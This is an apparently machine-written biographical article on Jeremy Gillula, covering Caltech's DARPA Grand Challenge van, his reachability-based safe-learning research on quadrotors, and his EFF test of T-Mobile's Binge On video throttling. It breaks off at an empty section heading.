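# Jeremy Gillula: from safe robot control to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's software projects

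## From a driverless van at Caltech to a quadrotor backflip at Stanford, 2002–2010

Jeremy Gillula, a computer scientist, led the mapping work on a driverless van that raced in the Nevada desert in 2005, while he was an undergraduate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). A short Carnegie Council profile, *Jeremy Gillula*, dates his Caltech degree to 2006 and his Stanford doctorate in computer science to 2013. At Stanford he worked on control software with a mathematical proof of safety, first for a small four-rotor helicopter and later, in his thesis, for machines that learn while they operate. By October 2014 he was staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group. He later directed its technology projects, and has since been a privacy engineer at Google.

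### Team Caltech, Bob and Alice

The desert race was the DARPA Grand Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million in 2004 and $2 million in 2005 to the team whose vehicle finished a long off-road course fastest, in under ten hours, with no driver and no remote control. Two hours before the start, each team received a file of GPS waypoints with a corridor width and a speed limit for every stretch. The vehicle's sensors and software had to find the obstacles inside the corridor and a way around them.

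Accounts differ on when Caltech's team began. *DARPA Technical Paper* (Murray, Burdick and colleagues, 2005) gives April 2002, while *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation* (Cremean, 2006) gives February 2003. The later date seems more likely because DARPA only announced the race in July 2002. The team's first vehicle, a Chevrolet Tahoe named Bob, covered about 1.3 miles of the 142-mile course in March 2004. According to DARPA's note on the run, reproduced in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), Bob veered off course, went through a fence and could not get back through it. This was a decent result for that day, since only six vehicles got past the first mile and the best stopped at 7.4 miles.

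For 2005 the team built Alice, a Ford E-350 van with off-road suspension, a rack of computers and seats for a safety driver and three programmers. According to Murray (2007) in *Project-Based Teaching*, 50 undergraduates worked on it for about a year. Cremean, a doctoral student who helped lead them, credits Gillula with leading Alice's sensor fusion and mapping, the software that combined readings from many sensors into one picture of the ground ahead. Among the other students, Dima Kogan worked on the path planner, Laura Lindzey wrote the software that kept the van on its planned path, and Alex Stewart wrote the supervisory layer that dealt with faults. *Integrated Stereovision for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle Competing in the Darpa Grand Challenge* (Göransson and Johannesson, 2005) records that Gillula also worked on the stereo camera hardware with Erik Johannesson, a visiting student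 from Lund University. The team's journal article, *Alice* (Cremean, Foote and colleagues, 2006), lists him among thirteen authors, with the students in alphabetical order.

Alice sensed terrain mainly with laser range finders (LADAR), which timed the return of light pulses along a single scanning plane, and stereo cameras, which calculated distance from small differences between two images of the same scene. Each sensor fed its own elevation map, a grid 200 metres on a side with the van at the centre and cells 40 centimetres across. The software converted each elevation map into a speed map, in which every cell held the highest speed at which any part of the van could safely cross it, from zero for a steep step to a high value for flat ground. It then merged the speed maps using a weighted average, with hand-chosen weights that favoured the sensors aimed closest to the van. The software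 also added road detection and the race corridor to the merged map, and the planner searched it for the quickest path that the van could physically drive, up to 100 metres ahead.

Cremean gives calibration as the reason for merging speeds rather than heights. If two sensors measure the same flat road, but a small mounting error makes one read 20 centimetres higher than the other, a map that merges their heights will contain false 20-centimetre steps, which the software will treat as obstacles. Each sensor's separate map is flat, so each yields a high speed and the average is right. The team's technical paper of August 2005 describes merging elevations instead, but both Cremean and the Lund students describe the race vehicle as merging speeds, so the paper probably reflects a design that the team dropped.

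In testing, the method repeatedly showed a flaw that Gillula (2006), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Real-Time Mapping on an Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, calls the "disappearing obstacle" problem. A long-range LADAR would correctly detect a post or a bush. As the van approached, a short-range LADAR sweeping upward from the ground would hit only the bottom of the obstacle. Because the weights favoured the short-range sensor, the obstacle shrank or vanished from the map for a moment, and the planner would plot a shortcut through it. By the time the short-range beam reached the top, the van was often too close to take another path.

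### Why Alice crashed

Alice had driven more than 300 miles of desert autonomously before the race, and it completed three of its four qualifying runs. It left the start at 9:03 a.m. on 8 October 2005. About four minutes later, two mid-range LADARs went into an error mode, and repeated software resets did not restore them.

Half an hour in, after roughly 8 miles, the course looped back past the start area and under high-voltage power lines, and the GPS signal degraded. The software kept an estimate of the van's *state*, the numbers that describe a machine at one moment, in this case its position, heading, speed and tilt. When this estimate had drifted about 4 metres from the GPS position, the software stopped the van to correct it. But the GPS receiver was reporting large errors, so the estimator gave its readings little weight. The estimate converged slowly, and after a few seconds the estimator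 wrongly registered that the correction was finished. Alice set off with its heading estimate several degrees out (about 5 according to Göransson and Johannesson, about 8 according to Cremean).

The van was now bearing right, next to a row of concrete barriers, while its software calculated that it was driving straight down the corridor. The long-range sensors detected the barriers, but the software put them in the wrong place on the map. The short-range LADAR put them in the right place when Alice was almost touching them. Alice hit one at 6.3 metres per second, about 14 miles per hour. *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005), an account from the University of Florida, which had a rival team, describes the van suddenly turning right, knocking the barrier over and starting up the embankment behind it. The Lund students add that the press section was on the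 other side and that photographers ran. DARPA's officials stopped the van by radio. Once it was stationary, the state estimate moved another 9.5 metres, to nearly the correct position.

People who had worked on the van stress different causes of the crash. Cremean traces it to the bad state estimate, but lists things that could still have prevented it, including a response to the loss of two sensors and lower speeds over ground that only the long-range sensor had seen. Göransson and Johannesson think working mid-range LADARs would probably have shown the barriers in time, but concede that the van might have taken a similar path regardless, since its map showed no other way to go. They also admit that their own stereo cameras should have detected the barriers, and suspect that a filter made them miss the barriers by discarding points too close to the ground. Gillula says one of the major causes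 was that the map held no measure of confidence, so Alice drove as fast over ground seen only by its least accurate sensor as over ground covered by several good ones.

That is a criticism of the part of the system he had led, and his senior thesis of June 2006 is an attempt to repair it. Each cell of the new map holds two numbers, an estimated height *z* and a variance *P* that measures how uncertain the estimate is. A new reading arrives with its own height *z*ₘ and variance *R*, which the software works out from an error model of the sensor and from the uncertainty in the van's state. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for combining noisy measurements, then updates the cell:

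*z*_new = (*R z* + *P z*ₘ) / (*P* + *R*)  and  *P*_new = *P R* / (*P* + *R*).

The filter gives less weight to the less certain of the two heights, and the variance falls with every reading. It doesn't stop obstacles from disappearing, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a long-range sensor has put a post at 1 metre with a variance of 0.04, and a short-range sensor then reads its base at 0.2 metres with a variance of 0.01. The new estimate is 0.36 metres, which removes most of the post. So Gillula added a statistical test before the filter. The software holds new readings in a buffer until they either clearly agree with the existing height or clearly contradict it, and only then merges them. Because the readings are merged in either case, the test only delays the merge, and Gillula accepts that it could also delay the detection of a real obstacle.

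Gillula tested the method on Alice with a person driving. The new maps had far fewer empty cells, and their variances followed the sensor coverage as they should. In a recorded case where the old software lost a bush, the new software kept it. Obstacles still vanished in some cases, though to a smaller extent, and choosing the test's thresholds took a lot of trial and error, so the results were more mixed than the thesis's claim that the problem was solved. Gillula did not turn the variances into speed limits, but he strongly recommended that somebody do so.

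The method might have saved Alice by slowing the van down, because long-range readings would have carried a high variance whatever else went wrong. But the method takes the uncertainty of the state estimate as an input, and according to Cremean, Alice assigned high confidence to an estimate that was wrong. Some of that false confidence would have carried over into the map.

Gillula also wrote about the project for a wider engineering audience with his teammate Jeremy Leibs. In *How to teach a van to drive*, Gillula and Leibs (2006) conclude that Alice failed to win but succeeded in its original purpose of teaching students engineering: how to apply theory to the real world, how to debug and live with a schedule, and above all how to work as a team on a complex problem. This account of the purpose is partly hindsight. Göransson and Johannesson, writing two months after the race, say the goal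 was to win. But Cremean lists both aims and puts education ahead of winning, and teaching was clearly an aim from early on, since the project gave course credit to dozens of undergraduates.

### Tomlin's laboratory and the idea of a safe set

Gillula did his doctorate at Stanford. His Stanford Law School biography includes the joke that he believes in "never taking the straightforward path to anything", with the example that he earned a Stanford computer science degree by working on robotics with an electrical engineering professor from the University of California, Berkeley. The professor was Claire Tomlin, who runs the Hybrid Systems Laboratory. By 2010 Tomlin was at Berkeley, while Gillula and two other doctoral students in the group, Haomiao Huang and Michael Vitus, were at Stanford. They flew a set of research quadrotors called STARMAC, the Stanford Testbed of Autonomous Rotorcraft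 for Multi-Agent Control.

A *hybrid system* changes continuously within each mode and switches between modes. A quadrotor doing aerobatics is a good example, because an engineer can design one simple controller for starting a flip and another for ending it. The switch is dangerous because a recovery controller that works from a gentle tilt may fail if it takes over when the vehicle is too low or spinning too fast.

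Tomlin's group approached this through *reachability analysis*, which means computing the states from which a system can reach, or be forced into, a given set of states. The system's state depends on the *control input*, which the controller chooses, such as the thrust of each rotor, and on the *disturbance*, which it does not choose, such as wind, motor noise and errors in the model. The analysis assumes only that the disturbance stays within a bound. The *unsafe set* contains the states from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. A quadrotor one metre up and falling fast is in this set, even though it has not hit anything yet. All other states make up the *safe set*, where some control input can still avoid failure. The *capture set* contains the states from which the controller can bring the system to a target within a fixed time despite the worst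 disturbance.

The mathematics treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game. Wind has no aims, of course, but a plan that survives an opponent who always picks the worst gust will survive any real gust within the bound. Let *x* be the state, *u* the control input and *d* the disturbance, and let *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) be the rate at which the state changes. Define a function *J* that is negative inside the forbidden region (below ground, say) and positive outside it, and write *p* for its gradient, the direction in which *J* rises fastest. Then *p*ᵀ*f* is the rate at which *J* changes as the vehicle moves. For safety, the quantity to compute is

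*H*\* = max over *u* of min over *d* of *p*ᵀ*f*.

The controller pushes *J* up, away from the ground, and the disturbance pushes it down. For capture, *J* is negative inside the target and the roles swap, so that *H*\* = min over *u* of max over *d* of *p*ᵀ*f*. In both cases a computer starts from the set in question at time zero and works backwards, solving

∂*J*/∂*t* + min(0, *H*\*) = 0.

Because of the minimum with zero, the set can grow but never shrink as the calculation goes further back in time, so the unsafe set for two seconds includes every state that leads to a crash within one. States where *J* ends up negative belong to the unsafe set or, in the other version of the game, to the capture set.

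### The backflip

In 2010 the three students, who contributed equally, and Tomlin published *Design of Guaranteed Safe Maneuvers Using Reachable Sets* at the IEEE's robotics and automation conference. In their demonstration, a STARMAC quadrotor performed a backflip by itself. They derived in advance the regions in which it could switch safely from one part of the flip to the next.

The flip has three modes. In the *impulse* mode the rotors set the vehicle spinning. In the *drift* mode the motors are off, and it turns over and falls freely. In the *recovery* mode the motors come back on and bring it to a hover. The motors have to be off in the middle because the blades have a fixed pitch and can push in only one direction, towards the top of the vehicle. When the vehicle is upside down, that direction is the ground, and any thrust would add to the fall. (A quadrotor with variable-pitch blades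 can reverse its thrust, and at least one has flown inverted.)

The design works backwards from the state the vehicle should end in, close to level and barely rotating. The first step is to compute the capture set of the recovery mode, which is all the combinations of tilt and rotation rate from which recovery will reach that state. A region inside that set becomes the target for the drift mode. With the motors off, there is no control input to choose, so the drift capture set contains the states from which free rotation will carry the vehicle into the target region whatever the disturbance does. A region inside the drift capture set becomes the target for the impulse. In flight, each mode therefore ends in a state from which the next mode can reach its own target.

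The safe starting height also has to be worked out backward from the recovery. If the rotors can produce a net upward acceleration *a* during recovery, even against the worst disturbance, a vehicle falling at speed *v* needs a height of at least *v*²/2*a* to stop before it hits the ground. Any lower height is in the unsafe set. If the vehicle starts the drift with no vertical speed and falls for 0.4 seconds, with a disturbance adding 5% to gravity, it drops about 0.8 metres and reaches about 4.1 metres per second. With *a* at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 1.7 metres to stop, or about 2.5 metres in total. A start from 2 metres is therefore already unsafe, although the problem won't be apparent until the recovery begins. These figures are only illustrative, and the real calculation used the specific controller designed for each mode.

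The group split the problem in two because a single calculation, though preferable, was intractable. A flip in a vertical plane has a six-dimensional state: horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate of change of each. The method solves its equation on a grid, which at 100 points per dimension would need a trillion points in six dimensions, against 10,000 in two. The group used tilt and rotation rate for the capture sets, and height and vertical speed for the unsafe sets. Because tilt determines how much of the rotors' thrust acts upward, the height calculation has to assume something about the rotation.

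The vehicle in the tests had a mass of 1.1 kilograms, and the analysis allowed for disturbances of about 5% of the thrust it needs to hover, or roughly half a newton. The paper reports three successful flips. In each, the measured tilt and rotation rate stayed inside the computed capture sets, and each switch of mode fell within its target region. The flights test the model, since the measured paths could easily have strayed out of the sets if the real disturbances had been much larger than 5% or the motors much slower than assumed. Three flights can't confirm a claim about every possible disturbance, so that claim rests on the proof.

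Other trials failed because of software bugs, a broken sonic ranger (which measures height by the echo of a sound pulse) and sensors that saturated, meaning that the motion exceeded the largest value they could report. None of these counts as a disturbance in the game. The proof assumes that the controller knows the state and that the program carries out the control law as designed, and its guarantee does not hold when either assumption is false. If the height sensor fails, a vehicle can be deep inside the unsafe set while its software calculates that it is safely above the ground. Something similar had happened to Alice beside the concrete barriers.

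## Letting a robot learn without crashing, 2011–2019

Gillula and his colleagues designed every controller for the backflip before the quadrotor left the ground. In his doctoral thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, Gillula (2013) addresses a harder case, a machine that works out its own controller while it is running. The usual technique is reinforcement learning, in which software tries control inputs, scores the results and shifts towards those that scored well. This is riskier outside simulation, because a real helicopter may not survive its first crash. Gillula notes that roboticists had rarely used the technique on real hardware because misleading data could lead the robot to do something catastrophic.

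People who trained real machines mostly found ways to make failure harmless. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), which Gillula co-wrote, cites a pilot who could take over an autonomous helicopter by remote control, an empty test track for a car practising power slides, and a net around an aerobatic quadrotor. These measures don't carry over well to other settings, and handovers to a human pilot are a common cause of accidents. Training in simulation first shortens the risky phase but doesn't remove it, since the real machine never quite matches the simulated one.

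### A safety controller around the learner

Gillula's method, Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability (GSOLR), adds a second controller that overrides the learning algorithm only when necessary.

An engineer writes down an approximate model of the machine and a bound on the disturbance. A computer then solves the game between control and disturbance, which yields the safe set and, for each state, the control input that best keeps the machine inside it. During operation, the learning algorithm can apply any control input while the state is inside the safe set. When the state reaches the edge, the safety controller takes over and applies the precomputed input until the state is back inside.

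Intervening only at the edge is enough because the state changes continuously. A quadrotor can't go from a safe combination of height and speed to an unsafe one without crossing the edge between them, and at every point on the edge some control input will keep it inside, whatever the disturbance. The guarantee therefore holds for any learning algorithm, even one with bad settings or no useful controller at the start. The drawback is that the algorithm can never operate beyond the edge, even where the bound was too conservative and the vehicle would have been fine.

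### Keeping a ground vehicle in view

Gillula demonstrated GSOLR on a simulated inverted pendulum (a rod balanced upright on its pivot) and then on a real quadrotor. In the quadrotor experiment, which he and Tomlin published in 2011, the aircraft had to keep a moving ground vehicle in view while building a model of how the vehicle moved. The software started with limits on the vehicle's motion but no model of it, so it treated the vehicle's movements as part of the disturbance. The safe set contained the states from which the quadrotor could keep the vehicle in view even if the vehicle made the moves hardest to follow within those limits.

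The task was a good test because safety conflicted with learning. According to Xiao (2016), in *A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control*, hovering higher was safer but yielded less information about the target. The reason is probably geometric. For example, a camera with a 60-degree field of view would see a strip of ground about 1.15 metres wide from a height of 1 metre, and 2.3 metres wide from 2 metres. At 2 metres, the target has further to go before it leaves the picture, but each pixel covers twice the width of ground, so measurements of the target's position are coarser.

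The experiment compared GSOLR with a controller that only learned and a controller that only kept the target in view. Like the safety-only controller, GSOLR guaranteed that the target would stay in view, but it also learned how the target moved. Xiao also describes a side effect called chattering, in which the system oscillates rapidly between the learning algorithm and the safety controller. This can happen because GSOLR handles learning and safety separately, so the learning algorithm can keep steering towards the edge while the safety controller keeps pushing back.

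### Learning how large the disturbances are

GSOLR needs a disturbance bound before the machine starts, and this bound is easy to misjudge. A bound that is too large shrinks the safe set and leaves the learning algorithm little room to work in, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the real machine if the bound is too small.

Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, deal with this by learning the disturbance as well. While the controller is learning, their method, Iterated GSOLR (IGSOLR), measures the disturbance, which is the gap between the vehicle's actual motion and the model's prediction. It fits a model to these measurements, recomputes the safe set with the new bound, and repeats these steps as more data arrive.

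The fitted disturbance depends on the state, as real disturbances do. For example, a quadrotor gets extra lift close to the ground, so the model's error at 20 centimetres may differ a lot from its error at 2 metres. A single bound for the whole room has to be large enough to cover the largest error anywhere in it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a craft is falling at *v* = 2 metres per second, and its rotors provide *a* = 4 metres per second squared of net upward braking in still air. A disturbance of up to *d* pushes it down. The height it needs to stop is

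*v*² / (2(*a* − *d*)).

With *d* at 1 metre per second squared, this is 4/6, or 0.67 metres. If flight data reduce *d* to 0.25, it falls to 4/7.5, or 0.53 metres, which gives the learning algorithm another 13 centimetres of usable height. At 4 metres per second the gain is four times as large, about 53 centimetres, which is a lot in a laboratory with a ceiling under 3 metres.

Gillula and Tomlin used IGSOLR to learn an altitude controller on a real quadrotor. The vehicle stayed safe during learning, and the learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. As far as they knew, nobody in robotics had previously learned worst-case disturbances online to guarantee safety. Because they compared the learned controller with their own hand-tuned one, the experiment is better evidence that learning on hardware was practical than that the learned controller was especially good.

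IGSOLR was unusual in letting flight data change the safety analysis itself. This gives the learning algorithm more freedom, but bad data can weaken the safety guarantee. Learning-based model predictive control, a rival approach from the same period that Xiao compares with GSOLR, also learns a better model in flight, and a quadrotor using it caught a hand-thrown ball 90% of the time. But it uses the learned model only to improve performance, and enforces safety with the original model, which never changes. In one test, the vehicle stayed stable when researchers fed noise into the learned part. The method's guarantee requires a linear model, but GSOLR's does not.

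### From the thesis to a general framework

A few seconds of flight won't usually include the worst disturbance, so the software has to infer a bound on the disturbance from its measurements. A group at Berkeley developed a statistical way to do this. In December 2014 Anayo Akametalu, Jaime Fisac, Gillula, Shahab Kaynama, Melanie Zeilinger and Tomlin presented "Reachability-based safe online learning with Gaussian processes" at a control conference in Los Angeles. A Gaussian process uses measurements at some states to estimate the disturbance at every other state, with a standard deviation that generally grows with distance from the data. The bound at each state is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of that deviation (1.96 for 95% confidence), so it is generally tighter where the vehicle has flown more.

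In one of the group's flights, a quadrotor started in mid-air with every gain in its learned controller set to zero. Its task was to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. The learned controller commanded no thrust, so the quadrotor dropped. At the edge of the safe set, the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the vehicle stopped just above the floor. It chattered there for a while, which slowed the learning, because data collected during an override don't show how the learned controller would have performed. At about 40 seconds, the quadrotor climbed away under the learned controller. By about 60 seconds, it was roughly tracking the path, and the safety controller took over only on the fast descents.

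Akametalu (2017) credits this flight to the 2014 paper in slides for a talk. Fisac and colleagues describe the flight in full and say that the disturbance bound stayed fixed at 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction throughout. So although the flight belongs to the later project, it demonstrates Gillula's original GSOLR.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues combined the earlier methods into a general framework and added a check on the model during flight. They posted the paper in 2017 and published the journal version in July 2019. Gillula's part in the early work is clear, since he wrote the thesis and was first author of the 2012 IGSOLR paper with his supervisor. He was third of six authors on the 2014 paper and fifth of six on the general framework paper, which lists his affiliation as the EFF and Fisac and Akametalu as joint first authors. Akametalu's slides credit Gillula and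 Tomlin with learning the disturbance and then recomputing the safe set. Author order is weak evidence of who did what, but this record is consistent with Gillula supplying the starting point and his co-authors doing most of the later work.

### When the disturbance bound is wrong

The proof for this method covers only disturbances within the bound, so Kaynama overstates the guarantee in writing, on a web page about the project, that a user can run any learning algorithm knowing that "the system could never go unstable or jeopardize safety". If the falling craft's software has learned a bound of 0.25 metres per second squared but the real disturbance is 2, the craft needs 1 metre to stop. A safety controller that waits until 0.53 metres will apply the right control input too late, and the craft will hit the ground at about 1.4 metres per second.

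Such errors happen on real hardware. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) describes a quadrotor with a reachability-based safety filter built on a model in which the vehicle could change its tilt instantly. The real vehicle responded with a delay, and the filter failed to keep it safe.

Fisac and colleagues address this by continuing to test the bound in flight. After each new measurement, the software calculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used to compute the safe set. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the vehicle is well inside the safe set. Suppose the original estimate of the disturbance was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, so that the 95% bound runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new data move the estimate to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability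 that the true value is within the old bound drops from 95% to about 64%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety controller would take over.

A theorem in the same paper partly justifies relying on the safety controller just when its model looks wrong. The solution of the game gives each state a safety value, the margin from failure that the controller can guarantee from then on. States with equal values form contours, with the edge of the safe set at zero. Earlier work had assumed that the bound must be correct everywhere. Fisac and colleagues prove that it only has to be correct along one whole contour between the vehicle and the edge, because the safety controller can hold the vehicle there. Intervening early leaves more contours along which the bound could be correct.

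They tested the check in two ways. In one flight, the software computed a new safe set from only 10 seconds of data, and the set was too permissive. The vehicle then measured disturbances close to the limit of the new bound, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor. These interventions stopped after the software used 20 seconds of data to compute a more cautious set. In the other test, a fan on the floor began blowing at a small quadrotor about 45 seconds into the flight. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with the check it stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

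The fan test is good evidence that the method can fail without the check and that the check is useful. But the version used in flight gives only a local assurance that the safety value at the current state will probably not fall. A stronger version estimates the probability that the bound holds along a whole contour, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time. Both versions also assume that the disturbance varies smoothly from state to state, so a sudden gust with no weaker air around it could do damage before the software had any measurements of it.

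Researchers are still working on how to get a trustworthy bound from flight data. *Specification-Guided Safe Learning for Robotic Systems*, a 2025 chapter, focuses on tightening the bounds on a robot's behaviour as data arrive, which methods that rely on data collected in advance can't do. In *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees* (2026), a Gaussian process again learns the disturbance, and in a test with strong disturbances it brings the tracking error back under 10 centimetres. The paper leaves for future work experiments on a real quadrotor and online calibration of the uncertainty bounds from flight data, which is much the same calibration that IGSOLR attempted early on.

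### The cost of more dimensions

Another objection is that the calculation becomes impossible for complicated machines, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Tomlin's group had already run into this problem with the backflip. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a four-dimensional calculation that took three days, and puts the limit for exact solutions at five dimensions. A full model of a quadrotor has twelve, so Fisac and colleagues described theirs with just its height and vertical speed. Updating the disturbance bound and the safe set then took about 2 seconds.

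Gillula worked on this at Berkeley with Kaynama, then a postdoctoral researcher in Tomlin's group. Gillula was first author of their April 2014 conference paper and second author of the longer version. The longer version, *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014), replaces the grid with random sampling. The algorithm starts from a state known to be safe, picks a random direction, and follows it to the point where the state would break a constraint, such as a speed limit. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the two points, each time simulating the system to test whether some sequence of control inputs would keep it within the constraints. Ten halvings locate the edge of the safe set to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. After repeating this in many directions, the algorithm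 joins the safe points it has found. Because the true safe set is convex, the resulting shape lies inside it, so any error is on the cautious side.

The method also accounts for digital controllers, which measure the state only at intervals and hold the control input constant in between. The algorithm shrinks the permitted region by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the sampling interval, so that the system can't leave the region and return between two measurements. Kaynama and colleagues demonstrated the method on a twelve-dimensional flight problem, where a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁴ points.

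They handled the extra dimensions by making the problem much simpler. The model must be linear and the constraints convex, and the basic formulation includes no disturbance. Kaynama and Tomlin (2014), in *Benchmark*, show results for a quadrotor close to hovering, where a linear approximation is reasonable, though it would be poor for a backflip.

Later researchers have mostly tried to keep the nonlinear model and use machine learning to approximate the solution. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) applied a learned safety controller to a seven-dimensional quadrotor model and tested it on a small real quadrotor, which stayed well within the computed error bound. The method gives a strict guarantee if the worst-case disturbance is known exactly, but the flight test used an approximation of that disturbance, so the guarantee did not apply. *Scalable Learning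 of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) came closer to IGSOLR's original loop. When a simulated ten-dimensional quadrotor ran into unexpected wind, the software confined it to a smaller part of the safe set while recomputing the guarantee, then lifted the restriction.

By October 2026 learned methods had reached 13 dimensions. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks in advance to approximate the safety value, so that a robot can estimate it in real time around newly detected obstacles. A robot's guaranteed future clearance can never be more than its present clearance, so Derajić computes the present clearance directly and has the network learn only how much to subtract for factors such as speed and heading. Even a badly trained network therefore can't mark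 a position inside a detected obstacle as safe. But it can subtract too little and mark a state as safe when the robot is already going too fast to stop. Derajić calls the trained functions barrier "candidates" because learned safety functions lack the guarantee of the exact solution.

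## Staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Gillula had moved to the EFF by October 2014, when he appeared on a Carnegie Council podcast about threats to personal data from hackers and government agencies. The EFF is a nonprofit founded in 1990. According to *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), it works through lawsuits, policy analysis, grassroots activism and technology development.

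A staff technologist explains technology to the EFF's lawyers and activists. *EFF's Staff* (2013), a copy of the organisation's 2011 staff page, credits Seth Schoen with creating the position, which also involves explaining to the public what technology products really do. EFF technologists also run experiments. Peter Eckersley, then the technology projects director, ran the first controlled tests to confirm that the cable company Comcast was disrupting file sharing. Comcast did this with forged "reset" packets, which tell two computers to drop their connection.

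Gillula's biographies describe robotics as a detour. InfoconDB's *Dr. Jeremy Giliula*, which misspells his name, says the allure of building robots "sidetracked" him at a young age from his ultimate goal of protecting digital civil liberties. His author page at GOOD adds that working on drones and autonomous cars taught him their benefits but also better prepared him to guard against their dangers to privacy. Both versions are partly a joke, and an ambition from before college is hard to check. He spent about a decade on robotics and didn't entirely give it up afterwards.

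Gillula's subjects at the EFF included net neutrality, mobile privacy, drones and driverless cars. Stanford Law School also lists algorithmic fairness and transparency among them. His best-known work at the EFF was an experiment on a mobile phone network.

### The Binge On test

In November 2015 the mobile operator T-Mobile launched Binge On, which let customers watch video from 24 services, including Netflix, Hulu and HBO, without using up their data allowance. This is called *zero-rating*. It helped customers because T-Mobile cut them to very slow "2G" speeds once they had used their allowance. Any lawful video service could join free of charge if T-Mobile could reliably recognise its streams. T-Mobile also said it would "optimize" video for small screens, typically to 480p, which is 480 lines high and about as sharp as a DVD.

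T-Mobile enabled Binge On for everyone, and customers who didn't want it had to opt out. The lawyer Marvin Ammori then pointed out in *Slate* that T-Mobile was optimizing all video, including video from services that had not joined. Some critics called this *throttling*, the deliberate slowing of some traffic. John Legere, T-Mobile's chief executive, had already called that accusation "flat out not true" at the launch (Legere 2015, *Music Freedom, Binge On*).

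The EFF published its own test in a post on 4 January 2016. Boing Boing's *T-Mobile's "Binge On" is just throttling for all video* (2016) and Vice credit the post to Gillula. He uses "we" in it, so colleagues may have helped with the measurements.

The EFF put a video on one of its own servers and fetched it with a phone on T-Mobile's 4G network, using an account with Binge On enabled. It compared four kinds of transfer:

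- playing the video in a web page
- downloading the video file to the phone's memory card
- downloading the video file with its name and its HTTP headers (the labels a server sends with a file) changed, so that they no longer identified it as video
- downloading a large file that was not a video.

The EFF ran each test over HTTP, which lets the network read the contents, and over HTTPS, which encrypts them. It used the same phone in the same place at roughly the same time of day and measured the speed every five seconds for about five minutes.

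The unencrypted video transferred at about 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps) whether the phone streamed or downloaded it. The disguised file was also throttled, but encrypted transfers were not.

The encrypted transfers served as the control. A weak signal, slow server or crowded network would also have slowed the encrypted copy of a file, so the difference had to come from equipment that was reading the traffic. The non-video file showed that T-Mobile was not slowing everything unencrypted. The plain download ruled out the video player as the cause. A player often fetches only the next few seconds of video, which can look like a slow connection, but a download normally runs as fast as the network allows. The server belonged to the EFF, which was not a Binge On partner, so the throttling extended beyond partner services.

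The EFF also checked whether T-Mobile had altered the video. It computed a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for both the downloaded file and the original. Even slight compression would have changed the hash. The two hashes matched in every test, so T-Mobile had slowed the download without altering the file.

T-Mobile confirmed this when the EFF asked. The company reduced the bandwidth and relied on the video service to adapt. Large services can do so because they store each video at several qualities, and the player switches to a smaller version when the connection slows. If a service has only one high-quality version, the video stutters. The limit also slowed downloads for people saving a video for later. At 1.5 Mbps, an hour of video encoded at 3 Mbps takes two hours to download.

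Gillula considered whether "downgrading" might be a fairer word than "throttling". He rejected it because downgraded traffic only gives way to other traffic and should run at full speed when the network has spare capacity, whereas the video stayed at 1.5 Mbps even when the connection could carry more.

The test's main weakness is that every measurement used an account with Binge On enabled. Encrypted transfers were a reasonable but indirect substitute for switching it off. The test also used only one phone in one place.

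### Legere's reply

Legere (2016) answered on 7 January in *Critics Beware! Binge On is about customer choices*. He accused the critics of "playing semantics" and argued that Binge On did not permanently slow anything, because customers could turn it off at any time. In a video reported by Fortune (2016), he compared it to a car's economy mode. The comparison is imperfect because a driver chooses economy mode, while T-Mobile had turned on Binge On for everyone.

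The same day, the EFF asked Legere on Twitter whether Binge On altered the video stream or just limited its bandwidth. Legere replied with another video. According to Consumerist's *T-Mobile CEO John Legere To Critics Of Binge On* (2016), he said that a proprietary technology detected the stream and selected the right bit rate for the device. This conflicts with what T-Mobile had told the EFF. He then asked, with an expletive, who the EFF was, why it was stirring up trouble, and who paid it.

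Hackett (2016), in *T-Mobile CEO*, reproduces two replies that Gillula posted under the name the_zeroth_law, presumably after Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm humanity. In one he complained that Legere had attacked the EFF for daring to ask a question, and in the other he wished Legere had admitted the mistake and fixed it.

Three days later Legere apologised for offending the EFF, though not for Binge On. In *Open Letter to Consumers about Binge On*, Legere (2016) also wrote that T-Mobile tried to detect all video and adjusted all streams. This conceded the EFF's point about which video T-Mobile was slowing, although he still called it optimizing. Fortune quoted another defence, that T-Mobile had explained at the November launch that Binge On would reduce video to DVD quality "even for non-free sites". This defence has some merit, because Legere's launch post had promised up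 to three times more video from services outside the programme. But a customer would have had to infer from that promise that T-Mobile was slowing those services down.

### The university study

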